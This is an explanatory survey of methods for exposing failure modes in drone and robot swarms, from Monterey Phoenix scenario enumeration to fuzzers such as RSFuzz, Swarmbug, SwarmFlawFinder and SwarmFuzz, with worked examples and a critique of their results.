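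A master's thesis by Revill (2016), *UAV Swarm Behavior Modeling for Early Exposure of Failure Modes*, illustrates the method with a battle between two swarms. Each drone fires once and hits or misses, then either falls or returns to base. With one drone on each side, these choices give 16 combinations. A rule that pairs every hit with one fallen opponent cuts them to four: both drones fall, both survive, only blue survives, or only red survives. The same rules allow 58 combinations of hits and losses at scope 2 (one or two drones per side) and 690 at scope 3 (one to three per side), even without distinguishing who shot whom.

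The pairing rule prevents two drones from hitting the same target, because two hits require two fallen opponents. The list is complete for these rules, but it omits duplicated attacks, which an armed swarm's designers would most want to see.

### The small-scope hypothesis

The justification for using a scope of only 2 or 3 to study a swarm of 250 is the small-scope hypothesis, which holds that most errors in a design show up in some small example. The computer scientist Daniel Jackson set out the hypothesis in a 2006 book on software design. Revill expected every failure pattern in the battle to appear by about scope 3.

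There is little direct evidence for the hypothesis. Revill cites a test by his adviser, Kristin Giammarco, in her 2012 dissertation on whether systems can work together. She used a different tool, the Alloy Analyzer, to check her model at scopes from 3 to 20, and found no behaviour at scope 20 that was missing at scope 3. This is encouraging, but it is one person's test of one kind of model, which did not represent a swarm.

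The Naval Postgraduate School also reports that users have exposed many serious errors at scopes of 1, 2 or 3. That is a good reason to try small scopes, but it doesn't show how many errors appear only at larger ones, because users who stop at 3 can't find those. Some swarm failures do need a larger scope. For example, the give-way-to-the-right rule jams a crossing with four drones but not with three, because at least one of the three has no drone on its right and can go, so an enumeration limited to three drones would miss the jam.

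### Revill's search-and-rescue swarm

Revill's main model describes a search for people in distress. The surroundings present objects, the drones look for them, and an operator checks whatever the drones decide to track. Revill first drew up a full mission with many more interactions, but found it too complicated for studying failures and kept only the main ones. At scope 1, the published code produces only four traces: the drone finds nothing, finds an object and dismisses it, tracks a target that the operator accepts, or tracks one that the operator rejects.

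He then added seven failures, each with a planned response:

| Failure | First response | If that doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Control surface, such as a rudder | Reboot its controller, then move the surface through its full range | Controlled crash |
| Autopilot | Operator takes manual control | Controlled crash |
| Loss of GPS | Try to reconnect for 20 seconds | Controlled crash |
| Drone leaves its geofence | Operator takes manual control | Controlled crash |
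| Loss of link to the ground station | Try to reconnect for 2 minutes | Automatic landing |
| Loss of link to the camera or other payload | Reboot the payload's controller | Return to launch, or automatic landing if the ground link has failed too |
| Unexpectedly low battery | Return to launch | Automatic landing |

Revill chose these seven failures rather than discovering them with the tool, and all of them can happen to a drone flying alone. He also left messaging between drones to later work, so the model could not show how false or outdated information spreads through a swarm.

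The exercise was more useful for finding gaps in the planned responses. For example, when a drone left its geofence, the return-to-launch procedure first deleted its old waypoints. The procedure for a lost payload link did not, although the same precaution made sense there. Revill noticed the difference only when he combined the failures in one model. But the combined model was slow to run and extremely hard to inspect, so he concluded that studying one failure at a time worked better. This approach misses combinations such as one drone losing GPS while another is flying home, when drones might start to interfere with each other.

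The rules themselves can also contain mistakes. The GPS model in the thesis's appendix is missing the symbol that should separate failed from successful reconnection. As printed, the model allows a drone to crash, then reconnect and fly home.

### A drone that finds a target when it should go home

The low-battery failure led to the thesis's best-known result. "Bingo fuel" is pilots' term for the point at which an aircraft has just enough fuel to get home. Revill counted reaching this point much too early as a failure, for instance 20 minutes into a flight that should last 60. His original rule had the drone return to launch, or land automatically if it could not get that far.

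In some traces, a drone detected a possible target and then immediately went home. The drone was following its rule, but it might be abandoning someone lost at sea. *Verification and Validation of Behavior Models using Lightweight Formal Methods* (Giammarco, 2017) describes the reverse order, in which the drone reaches bingo fuel and then finds and tracks a new target, which might save a life or lead to a crash.

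The published code allows a drone to find a target and run low in either order, but only at scope 2 or higher. At scope 1 the search loop runs once, so only one of these events can happen. The code also lets a drone land automatically and then start tracking a target, because nothing in the loop ends the search after a landing. A person has to know enough about the mission to recognise that this trace comes from a fault in the model rather than in the drone.

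Revill thought the original rule had the wrong priorities, since a life is worth more than a drone, and proposed two alternatives. In the first, the drone looks around once more before leaving. If it sees a possible survivor, the operator may let it keep tracking until its battery runs out, sacrificing the aircraft. In the second, the drone calls for help and the nearest other drone relieves it. It must call while it still has enough charge to wait and fly home, and the amount it needs keeps changing as the other drones move.

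Giammarco derived three possible requirements from the case:

- A drone that finds a possible target after reaching bingo fuel sends the operator the target's last known location and continues home.
- The drone asks the operator's permission before tracking the new target.
- The drone tracks only targets it found before reaching bingo fuel.

The enumeration cannot show which of these rules is best. Asking permission keeps open the option of sacrificing the drone, but it requires a working radio link. The last rule protects the drone, but on its own it could leave the operator unaware of the survivor.

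The tool could not reveal one gap in the relief plan. In Revill's code, a request for relief always leads to the event "nearest UAV arrives". He wrote no alternative in which the other drone misses the request or is also low on battery, so no trace shows the first drone waiting and no relief arriving.

### A worked example with two drones

The bingo-fuel case can happen to a single drone. A failure that needs two drones can take as few as four events. Suppose drones A and B are both tracking the same survivor, which wastes a drone. Both follow the same sensible rule. Each checks whether another drone is tracking the target, leaves to search elsewhere if so, and stays if not.

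Each drone checks before it acts, which leaves six possible orders:

| First | Second | Third | Fourth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A checks | A leaves | B checks | B stays | B tracks the survivor |
| B checks | B leaves | A checks | A stays | A tracks the survivor |
| A checks | B checks | A leaves | B leaves | Nobody does |
| A checks | B checks | B leaves | A leaves | Nobody does |
| B checks | A checks | A leaves | B leaves | Nobody does |
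| B checks | A checks | B leaves | A leaves | Nobody does |

The swarm loses the survivor whenever both drones check before either leaves. A drone tested alone with a recorded neighbour would appear to leave correctly, because the recording would keep tracking the target. The orders of events that lead to failure suggest a new requirement: if several drones are tracking a target, the one with the lowest number shall stay. If A is number 1 and B is number 2, A stays in every order.

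That seems to solve the problem only because the model has no batteries. If the modeller adds bingo fuel, a new trace appears in which B leaves because A is staying, and then A runs low and goes home. The design then needs another requirement, such as calling B back before A leaves. Finding no bad traces therefore shows only that the modelled events cannot combine badly within the scope.

How often the drones would lose the survivor depends on how long a drone takes to leave after checking and how quickly the other receives the news. The table doesn't measure that frequency. Monterey Phoenix can leave unrelated events unordered, so it could represent the last four rows as a single trace, which would change the share of bad outcomes from four in six to one in three.

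### Probabilities and the second collision

Later work attaches probabilities to the choices in a model. Quartuccio (2018), in *Identifying Decision Patterns Using Monterey Phoenix*, modelled a leader and a subordinate facing a possible emergency, as when a pilot concentrates on a landing-gear warning while the flight engineer sees the fuel running out. Seven two-way choices produced 128 traces. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its choices, each depending on what has already happened. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, modellers can now also attach quantities such as time, cost and power to events.

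*Exposing Bad Behavior in Operational Systems* (Philips, 2024) describes a mission in which a crewed vessel launches two uncrewed underwater vehicles to search along a data cable. Each vehicle surveys part of the area, then the two meet to exchange information, and a second vessel recovers them. After Philips removed illogical or irrelevant outcomes, 4,617 remained.

In one scenario, both vehicles are lost. The first hits an object it has not detected and is disabled. The second finishes its own survey and goes to the meeting point, but hears nothing from the first. It assumes that the first vehicle's survey is incomplete, sets off to finish it, and hits the same object. This is an emergent failure, since the second vehicle would not have gone there if the first had reported. Philips notes that modelling either vehicle alone would not have exposed it.

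Philips gives a 0.7% chance of a catastrophic collision in a 24-hour mission, and a 50% chance that the second vehicle's track passes close enough to hit the same object. Multiplying the two gives a chance of losing both vehicles of about one in 290 missions. Treating the collisions as independent, each with a 0.7% chance, would give about one in 20,000, which underestimates the risk by a factor of about 70.

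The programme chose to have the second vehicle finish the survey rather than go on to identify the targets already found. The second collision therefore remains possible, although Philips suggests offsetting the tracks to make it less likely. The models cost $30,000 and took four weeks to build, and the analysis cost another $6,000 and took a week. If the quoted replacement cost of $1.5 million is for one vehicle, the second collision costs about $5,250 per mission on average, so preventing it entirely would recover the $36,000 in about seven missions.

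### Events that nobody wrote down

Revill recounts that in a 2010 military exercise, a large hawk attacked and disabled a small drone. Monterey Phoenix would have listed that event only if a modeller had thought to include wildlife. Modellers can write automatic checks, such as one that flags any trace in which a drone tracks a new target after reaching bingo fuel, but someone has to think of the problem first. An expert reviewing thousands of traces may overlook an unfamiliar one.

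Quartuccio explains that the method is not meant for physical performance or spatial detail. A trace can include the event "path blocked", but it cannot show whether parking CCAST's drones 4 metres apart instead of 2 would prevent it. The language also does not simulate continuous motion. In Revill's GPS model, the 20-second limit appears only in the names of two alternative events, "less than" and "greater than", so the model cannot show where the drone drifts in the meantime. The method cannot model launch congestion among dozens of drones, both for these reasons and because it would need a much larger scope.

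The method is better suited to working out what a swarm must never do. *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Fasano and Silva, 2026) argues that US defence procurement lacks structured ways to write and test such negative requirements. An unwanted trace provides one, for example that two drones shall not both leave a target because each expects the other to stay. The trace also gives testers a specific failure to look for in a detailed simulator, where they can vary distances and message delays to see when it happens.

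## Searching with random sampling, evolution and distance-to-failure scores

A detailed simulator can run far more missions than anyone has time for, so testers need a method for choosing among them. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, set the problem out mathematically. In a slightly simplified form, it has these parts:

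- *x* is the list of inputs that the search can change, such as starting positions, obstacles, the wind at each moment, or the time at which a motor fails.
- The simulator turns *x* into a run, which is a record of what every drone did.
- *f*(*x*) is a score calculated from the run. It is positive if the swarm met the requirement, and zero or less if it failed.

Finding any *x* for which *f*(*x*) ≤ 0 is called falsification. Corso and colleagues distinguish it from two other tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Those two also need a probability model, *p*(*x*), of how often each set of inputs occurs in reality. None of the three requires knowing how the drones' software works internally.

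### Why the score should be graded

Suppose two drones fly at 10 metres per second along straight paths that cross at right angles. They have no avoidance rule, and a run fails if they come within 2 metres of each other. The search can delay drone 2's launch by *x* seconds, where *x* is between 0 and 60. A delay of 37 seconds would bring both drones to the crossing at the same time, but the search isn't given this value. The score is the smallest separation minus 2 metres, so *f*(*x*) = 7.07 × |*x* − 37| − 2.

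| Delay tried | Smallest separation | Pass-fail result | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 190.9 m | Pass | 188.9 |
| 20 s | 120.2 m | Pass | 118.2 |
| 36.8 s | 1.4 m | Fail | −0.6 |

After two runs, the graded score has fallen by 7.07 for each extra second of delay. At that rate it would reach zero at 36.7 seconds, so the search tries 36.8 and finds the collision. The pass-fail results for the same two runs are identical, so they can't guide the search. Random sampling would need about 106 runs on average, because the dangerous delays span only 0.57 seconds out of 60. If a second input also had to fall within such a narrow range, random sampling would need about 11,000 runs.

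Real swarms rarely produce such a tidy score. A drone that swerves left instead of right can make the score jump, and a search that accepts only improvements may get stuck at a low point that isn't a failure. Where the score does move steadily in one direction, software can repeatedly halve the search range, as one of the two fuzzers in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) does.

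### Random sampling and evolution

Random sampling draws inputs from *p*(*x*) and counts the failures. It needs no score and estimates the true failure rate, but rare failures require many runs. Estimating a rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 failures, so a failure like the stale-track attack, which might happen once in 100,000 missions, would take about 10 million runs. If *N* runs produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*N*, so 30,000 clean runs would rule out rates above about one in 10,000.

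Evolutionary search keeps a population of test cases and breeds new ones from those that caused the most trouble. In *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017) used it to design obstacle courses for ten simulated wheeled robots that had to cross a 6-metre square as a flock. Each test case was a set of obstacles, each defined by two position coordinates, a length, a width and an orientation. The software combined obstacles from two parent layouts, occasionally altered one at random, and rejected any layout that left no path to the goal.

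The score measured how well the flock held together. One part treated each robot's heading as an arrow and took the length of the average arrow, which is 1 if all the robots face the same way and close to 0 if they face in all directions. The other part was an entropy, which is 0 when the robots form one cluster and rises as they split up. A flock that never reached the goal counted as a total failure.

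Wei and colleagues sorted the splits into 20 types by comparing the speeds and directions of the two separating groups. In 8,000 runs, evolution found 17 types, including all 9 that random testing found. But the types are ranges of speed and angle, so two of them may have the same cause. The 8,000 runs also don't include those used to tune the evolutionary search for this arena and number of robots. The test ignored collisions between robots because the researchers assumed that bumping did no damage, but collisions would matter a great deal for aircraft.

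The number of types found levelled off after 20 to 40 generations of evolution, so Wei and colleagues ran 20 separate evolutions of 20 generations each for the comparison with random testing.

### The most likely failure

A search that can choose any wind will eventually find a hurricane that wrecks the swarm, which isn't very informative. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the failure that needs the least unusual disturbances. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the aim as:

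maximize ∏ *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), subject to the run ending in failure

Here *x*ₜ is the disturbance and *s*ₜ the state of the simulation at time step *t*, and ∏ means multiplying the probabilities for all the steps. Suppose gusts follow a bell curve, and a drone fails either after one gust of four standard deviations and three calm steps, or after four gusts of one standard deviation each. The second sequence is about 400 times as likely, so the search would rank it higher. A failure caused by ordinary gusts is also a more useful warning to a designer than one caused by a single extreme gust.

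The search learns by trial and error, guided by a score. Each step adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so likely disturbances lower the score only slightly. At the end of the run, a failure adds a fixed bonus, and a miss subtracts points in proportion to how far apart the aircraft passed. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which records the sequences tried so far as a tree, extends the branches that have scored well, and sometimes returns to neglected ones. The software controlled the disturbances indirectly by choosing the random seed for each step, so it could test a compiled program without access to its internals and replay any failure from its list of seeds.

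The program was a prototype of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that tells pilots when to climb or descend. A run failed if two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. Ordinary random sampling found none in the two-aircraft situations with the same computing time. We can't tell from these counts whether a third aircraft adds danger, because the two sets of starting situations came from different models.

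One of the three-aircraft failures was emergent. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages that determine which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go above and below it. In this failure, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so they all held the same vertical rate and kept flying towards one another. No test with two aircraft could have revealed this. The developers already knew about the problem, but the search found it without being directed to it.

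A variant of the method runs two versions of the software side by side and looks for cases where only one fails. In 27,000 runs, it found 28 near collisions with ACAS X that its predecessor, TCAS, avoided. In another 27,000, it found 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. Swarm developers could use the same comparison to find what a software update has made worse.

Which failures count as likely in these results depends on the probability model. Lee and colleagues point out that sudden, aggressive manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicted, because it left out the early warnings that make real pilots more careful. For a new drone swarm, testers may have little data on how often radio fades and GPS errors occur together.

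### How probable a failure is

Importance sampling makes rare events common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Testers draw the inputs from a distribution *q*(*x*) that favours trouble, and give each failed run a weight. The estimated probability of failure is:

*P* ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ), summed over the failed runs

The stale-track attack needed five independent events, each with a one-in-ten chance. If the simulator gives each event a one-in-two chance instead, about one run in 32 fails, and 10,000 runs contain about 312 failures. Each failure gets a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁵, or 0.00032. Adding the weights and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct failure probability, one in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 31 million runs to produce that many failures.

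The example is easy because the tester already knows which five events matter. A poor choice of *q* can miss a kind of failure altogether, and the estimate will then usually be too low, with no sign of the error. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes the cross-entropy method, which adjusts *q* over several rounds. Large swarms are harder to test this way because the weight is a product of ratios, one for every altered input, and with hundreds of inputs a handful of runs can dominate the total.

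Subset simulation avoids choosing *q* by approaching failure in stages. It runs random missions, keeps the 10% with the lowest scores, generates new missions similar to those, and repeats. Five stages, each keeping 10%, reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000. *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (Mishra, Maskell and colleagues, 2016) applied this to encounters involving unmanned aircraft and found that it could cut the number of samples by a factor of ten or more. It modelled traffic in shared airspace, not a coordinating swarm. The method needs a score that falls gradually as a mission gets closer to failure. In the stale-track case, a score based on the distance between the weapon and the nearest civilian vehicle might barely change until the last of the five events.

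### Scoring a written requirement

Separation is easy to score because it is already a distance. For more complicated requirements, testers can use signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time. Its symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "at some point". For example, a drone might have to stay more than 2 metres from its neighbour for 60 seconds and come within 5 metres of its goal during that time:

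□(*d* > 2) ∧ ◇(*g* < 5)

Here *d* is the distance to the neighbour, *g* is the distance to the goal, and ∧ means "and". The robustness score measures how much the run met or missed the requirement by.

| Time (s) | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* (m) | 40 | 12 | 3.5 | 9 | 25 |
| Separation margin, *d* − 2 | 38 | 10 | 1.5 | 7 | 23 |
| *g* (m) | 80 | 55 | 31 | 14 | 4 |
| Goal margin, 5 − *g* | −75 | −50 | −26 | −9 | 1 |

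"Always" takes the smallest margin, because one violation breaks the rule, so separation scores 1.5. "At some point" takes the largest margin, because one success is enough, so the goal scores 1. "And" takes the smaller of these two scores, so the robustness score is 1. If the drone had deadlocked 31 metres from its goal, the score would have been −26, so this requirement detects standstills as well as collisions.

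Taking the smallest value also hides information. If a change in the wind brought the drones within 3.1 metres of each other, the separation margin would fall to 1.1, but the overall score would still be 1 and would not reflect the progress towards a collision. Corso and colleagues add that variables with large values can dominate the score. Testers can rescale the variables, but they may not know the ranges in advance. They can also score each variable separately and have the software choose which one to work on next, but this makes the search more complicated.

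### RSFuzz

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RSFuzz*, used robustness scores to test three open-source swarm programs. Their fuzzer sends in a disturber, a drone that flies close to the swarm without touching it and provokes its avoidance rules. They wrote five behavioural constraints for the swarm:

- Each drone keeps a minimum distance from obstacles.
- Its speed stays within a limit.
- Its acceleration stays within a limit.
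- Its distance from nearby drones stays between a minimum and a maximum.
- The average position keeps getting closer to the goal.

RSFuzz turns each of five constraints into a number, rescales the numbers, adds them up for each drone and averages the totals over the swarm to get a score. It then targets the drone with the most influence on the others, simulates the swarm's next move for several possible positions of the disturber, and chooses the position that gives the lowest score. It repeats this until the mission fails or finishes. A mission fails if a drone hits an obstacle or another member of the swarm, or if the mission takes more than twice the normal time.

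In single-disturber mode, the disturber can move only as far as its speed allows. Multi-disturber mode has several disturbers, but only one is active at a time and the swarm cannot detect the others. In this mode, a disturber can also appear instantly at a new position, which no real drone can do, so the results show vulnerabilities in the swarm's software rather than what an attacker could do.

Zhou and colleagues compared both modes with SwarmFlawFinder, a 2022 fuzzer that measures how drones influence one another. Each tool ran 2,000 missions on each program.

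| Program and swarm size | Failed missions: SwarmFlawFinder | RSFuzz, single | RSFuzz, multi | Distinct flaws, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm, 4 drones flying in formation | 1,521 | 1,803 | 1,947 | 20, 24, 25 |
| Pietro's, 15 drones on search and rescue | 1,691 | 1,961 | 1,994 | 5, 7, 9 |
| Howard's, 6 drones visiting three destinations | 583 | 1,047 | 1,319 | 2, 4, 7 |

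Without a disturber, only 2% to 4% of missions failed with these programs and swarm sizes. RSFuzz was also faster, but its reported 38.4% gain in efficiency is an average over only the first two programs. Including the third lowers the gain to about 29%. For the search-and-rescue program, Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild SwarmFlawFinder from its published description, so that comparison depends on how closely their version matches the original.

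In a separate test on Adaptive Swarm, placing a disturber at random near a randomly chosen drone caused 278 failures in 2,000 missions. Choosing the drone by its influence on the others raised this to 373, choosing the disturber's position by score instead raised it to 514, and doing both raised it to 1,803. The score was therefore useful mainly when the disturber was already near a drone whose movements affected the rest.

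The most common type of failure changed with the size of the swarm. With four drones, 10% of Adaptive Swarm's failures were collisions between members and the rest were crashes into obstacles. With eight drones, 68% were collisions between members. Designers who tested only the smaller swarm would have got the wrong idea of what to fix.

In three of the five published formulas, a worse situation appears to raise the score instead of lowering it. If drones must stay between 2 and 10 metres apart, for example, the neighbour formula gives 4 at a safe distance of 6 metres but 9 at a dangerous 1 metre. These may be misprints, since the score clearly helped in the tests. The code is public, so readers can check.

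Zhou and colleagues also reproduced some of Adaptive Swarm's flaws with Crazyflies, which are palm-sized quadcopters. In the case they describe, the disturber occupied the spot that the formation planner had assigned to one drone. That drone swerved away and hit a second drone, which was hemmed in by an obstacle. The planner assigned positions without accounting for obstacles, and the avoidance software responded only to immediate threats. The flight shows that the failure can happen outside the simulator, but not how often, because they report no success rate. The other two programs had no flight tests.

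### How a score can mislead

A search may spend its time on near misses that never become collisions. In *SkySim* (2026), ten simulated drones were ordered to converge on a single point. Their separation briefly dropped slightly below the 0.8-metre threshold before the avoidance software pushed them apart. A search based on separation would score this run as close to failure and keep trying small variations of it. The head-on pair with barrier functions would mislead the search even more, because its score stays almost at zero although the real failure is the deadlock.

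Adding the drones' closing speed to the score would help. A pair 3 metres apart and closing at 5 metres per second would reach the 2-metre limit in 0.2 seconds, while the stationary pair would never reach it. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (2024) uses time to collision in this way for cars. But the estimate can jump whenever a drone turns, which makes the score harder to minimise step by step.

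Searches also tend to return the same failure many times. RSFuzz's 1,047 failures with Howard's program came from four flaws, and most of the failures happened around a sharp turn at the second destination, where the pull of the next goal overwhelmed the push away from obstacles. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) treats this repetition as a general weakness of falsification. Restarting from different places helps, as Wei and colleagues did, but each restart has to gather the same information again. Testers can also estimate the whole distribution of failures, which again requires a trustworthy *p*(*x*). *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that this estimation also yields individual failures and the most likely one.

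Another remedy is to group the failures afterwards. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested single drones with a fuzzer called SaFUZZ, which clusters similar failures, picks the most and least typical from each cluster, and runs more tests around those. In one case, switching to a position-holding mode during takeoff always failed after a short delay, failed 65% of the time after a medium delay, and never failed after a long one. The extra tests showed that the switch failed whenever the autopilot was still in the mode it used at the start of takeoff, and that the delay itself was not the cause. This analysis needs more simulation and a carefully designed failure check, which Chambers and colleagues found slow to build even with expert help.

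The score can also steer a search away from failures that the requirements do cover. RSFuzz found no timeouts in Adaptive Swarm, although SwarmFlawFinder found several. Zhou and colleagues explain that the obstacle constraint dominated the score, so the drones crashed before they could run out of time. They suggest giving more weight to progress, but a search tuned for timeouts may miss crashes, so testers would have to run both searches.

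Failures are hardest to catch when no requirement covers them. Pietro's program launches all its drones from one point and has no rule to keep them apart. In the first 200 tests, every failure was a collision between drones. The program's designer had not treated such collisions as failures, so Zhou and colleagues removed them from the score and the failure check. The final results for this program therefore leave them out, although real drones launched that way would still have hit each other.

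Unwanted traces from Monterey Phoenix can fill some of these gaps, and testers can also write rules about the swarm as a whole. *Distributed Monitoring of Robot Swarms with Swarm Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) does this using a swarm's centre, size and shape, so a rule could flag a swarm that suddenly splits in two even if nobody had predicted the reason. Such broad rules will raise false alarms, so someone has to watch the flagged runs to decide which matter.

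## Searching by measuring which drone influences which

A robustness score shows how close a run came to failing, but not which drone or obstacle was responsible. Testers can investigate this with a counterfactual run, which repeats the original with one drone or obstacle removed. If a drone swerves in the original run but flies straight once its neighbour is gone, the neighbour caused the swerve. Testers can use counterfactual runs to explain a failure they have found, or to steer a search towards the drones that most affect the others.

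### The degree of causal contribution

Jung, Ahad and colleagues (2021), in *Swarmbug*, expressed this comparison as a number, the degree of causal contribution. At each time step, their software records where a drone goes. It then removes one surrounding object, works out where the drone would have gone without it, and puts the object back. It does this for every obstacle and every other drone, then calculates:

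Δᵢ = |*P* − *P*ᵢ|

*C*ᵢ = Δᵢ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

- *P* is the drone's position in the original run.
- *P*ᵢ is the position it would have had without object *i*.
- Δᵢ is the distance between those two positions.
- *C*ᵢ is object *i*'s share of the total, which is its degree of causal contribution.

Suppose a drone is following a leader, with a second drone close beside it, a third far away and an obstacle ahead. The positions below are in centimetres east and north of where the first drone is now.

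| Run | Next position | Δ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (80, −20) | | |
| Without the obstacle | (98, 4) | 30 | 60% |
| Without the leader | (68, −20) | 12 | 24% |
| Without the near drone | (80, −28) | 8 | 16% |
| Without the far drone | (80, −20) | 0 | 0% |

The obstacle has the most influence at this moment, but the percentages don't show how strong that influence is. If every distance in the table were ten times smaller, the drone would hardly be moving off course, yet the percentages would be the same.

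Removing one object at a time can also hide a cause. If two drones hover one behind the other on a third drone's route, the third still has to turn when only one of them is removed. Each one's measured contribution may then be close to zero, although together they caused the turn. Testers could remove objects in pairs, but a large swarm has too many pairs to try them all.

### Tracing a crash to a setting

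Swarmbug uses these contributions to find badly chosen settings, such as the distance at which a drone starts to avoid an obstacle. Programmers would normally trace a bad command back through the code, but in a swarm program the trace usually leads to nearly all of the code. Jung and colleagues counted the links between variables in several programs and found an average of 1,693 plus another 1,207 for each drone, or nearly 14,000 for a swarm of ten.

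The main example is a crash in Adaptive Swarm, one of the programs RSFuzz later tested. Four drones were flying in a diamond when a moving obstacle pushed one follower towards another. The second follower then had to avoid the obstacle and two neighbours while keeping its place in the formation. These demands largely cancelled out, so it barely moved and the obstacle hit it.

Swarmbug examined how the contributions changed just before the crash and identified the obstacle as the most important influence. It then altered the program's settings one at a time to strengthen or reverse the trend in the obstacle's contribution. Doubling either the distance at which drones react to obstacles or the spacing between drones prevented the crash. Each change then passed 20 hours of further simulation, with 3,880 missions for the longer reaction distance and 1,211 for the wider spacing. Swarmbug ranked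 the longer reaction distance higher because it kept the contributions closer to those of the original swarm, while wider spacing would have changed the whole formation.

Jung and colleagues tried Swarmbug on one failure in each of four programs and obtained seven valid fixes. Developers of at least three of the programs confirmed the bugs and the fixes. A change can prevent crashes and still be a poor fix. For example, giving obstacle avoidance more weight in Adaptive Swarm let 96% of the test missions succeed, but it often made drones stall or fly backwards when an obstacle was still far away.

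Jung and colleagues also flew six Crazyflie quadcopters in a laboratory. The drones finished safely with the reaction distance doubled from 0.3 to 0.6. For comparison, the researchers picked a value of 0.4 by hand. It passed 200 simulations, but two drones collided in the real flight. The researchers seem to have flown each value only once, so chance may have affected the results. Even if the simulation matched reality exactly, 200 clean runs would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

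### Using influence to steer a search

Swarmbug starts from a known failure, while *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, by Jung, Ahad and colleagues, uses the same measure to look for new ones. It disturbs the swarm with an extra drone and varies where that drone starts and how it moves among the others. RSFuzz, by Zhou and colleagues, later used an extra drone too. SwarmFlawFinder and RSFuzz both count a crash or a long delay as a failed mission.

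Most fuzzers judge a test by whether it makes the program run new lines of code. This works badly for swarms because the control loop runs most of its code within the first few tests. Comparing the drones' positions has the opposite problem, since positions differ from run to run even when the tester changes nothing. As a compromise, SwarmFlawFinder plots each drone's contributions over the mission and measures how closely the curves match those from earlier missions, with 1 as a perfect match. To set the threshold for a match, Jung and colleagues repeated an unchanged mission 100 times and took the lowest similarity, which ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 depending on the program.

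The fuzzer makes a small change before trying again if a mission's curves look new, and a large change if they look familiar. It therefore searches for unfamiliar behaviour rather than near misses. This could help find failures that give little warning, such as the stale-track attack, but much unfamiliar behaviour is harmless.

The familiarity rule may also work poorly in large swarms. As printed, the algorithm treats a mission as familiar if any drone's curve matches an earlier one. A single disturber might affect only 5 drones out of 50, and the other 45 would then make almost every mission look familiar.

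Jung and colleagues ran the fuzzer for 24 hours on each of four open-source programs, with swarms of 4 to 15 drones, and found 42 flaws. They report that the developers confirmed all of the flaws and 34 of the proposed fixes. Each flaw is a distinct way to fail, and several can come from the same mistake in the code. In Adaptive Swarm, for example, 20 flaws came from six underlying causes.

One of those causes accounted for 502 of Adaptive Swarm's 1,554 failed missions. The program adds up a drone's pull towards the goal and its pushes away from other objects. In one mission, four drones were carrying a load on strings when an obstacle they could normally avoid moved towards them. The disturber flew between the leader and a follower, and the sum of the leader's push away from it and the other two forces pointed towards the obstacle, so the leader crashed. When the researchers reproduced this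 with real drones, the whole swarm fell because the strings tied the drones together.

The other example comes from SocraticSwarm, a search program in which drones bid for tasks. The program did not exclude crashed drones from the bidding, and if one won a task, the swarm waited indefinitely for it to finish. Any crash could cause this emergent failure, even without an outside disturber. Jung and colleagues fixed it with ten lines of code that take tasks back from crashed drones.

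Adaptive Swarm's fixes could interfere with one another, a problem that testers would miss if they approved each fix separately. With all the fixes installed, 104 missions still failed. One fix made the leader wait for drones that fell behind, and another made every drone avoid obstacles more strongly, so the swarm tended to stall. Jung and colleagues then halved two of the increases they had made to the avoidance settings, and another 24 hours of testing found no flaws.

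Jung and colleagues describe the degree of causal contribution as an approximation of the swarm's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues, who built the rival RSFuzz, criticize it for low precision and heavy computation. The amount of computation rises with the size of the swarm, because the software has to recalculate the drones' movements with each object removed in turn. *Toward Robust Swarm Algorithms via Precise Causal Analysis* (Jung, 2024) adds a system that makes the mission environment harder in order to provoke more complex behaviour.

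### One drone's false position, another drone's crash

An error in one member's position can also disturb a swarm. *SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) presents a fuzzer for such errors, and *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* describes an improved version. Both papers address deliberate falsification of satellite navigation, but the test runs entirely in software, adding a fixed error of 5 or 10 metres to one simulated drone's position for part of a mission. Designers can use it to check their own swarm before flying. It is relevant even without an attacker, since ordinary GPS error in the OFFSET swarm could reach 5 metres.

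In the main example, five drones are flying towards a destination with an obstacle in the way. Drone 5 is about to pass the obstacle safely on the right. A false position then makes drone 4 drift to the right, which widens the gap between the two. Drone 5's software steers it towards drone 4 to preserve the formation. This pull is stronger than the push away from the obstacle, so drone 5 flies into the obstacle, while drone 4, the only drone with a wrong position, is unharmed.

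An investigator who examined only the wreck of drone 5 would find no fault in it. Consensus among the drones doesn't help either, because they all already agree on the false position. The partial failures that held back the e-pucks also spread in much this way.

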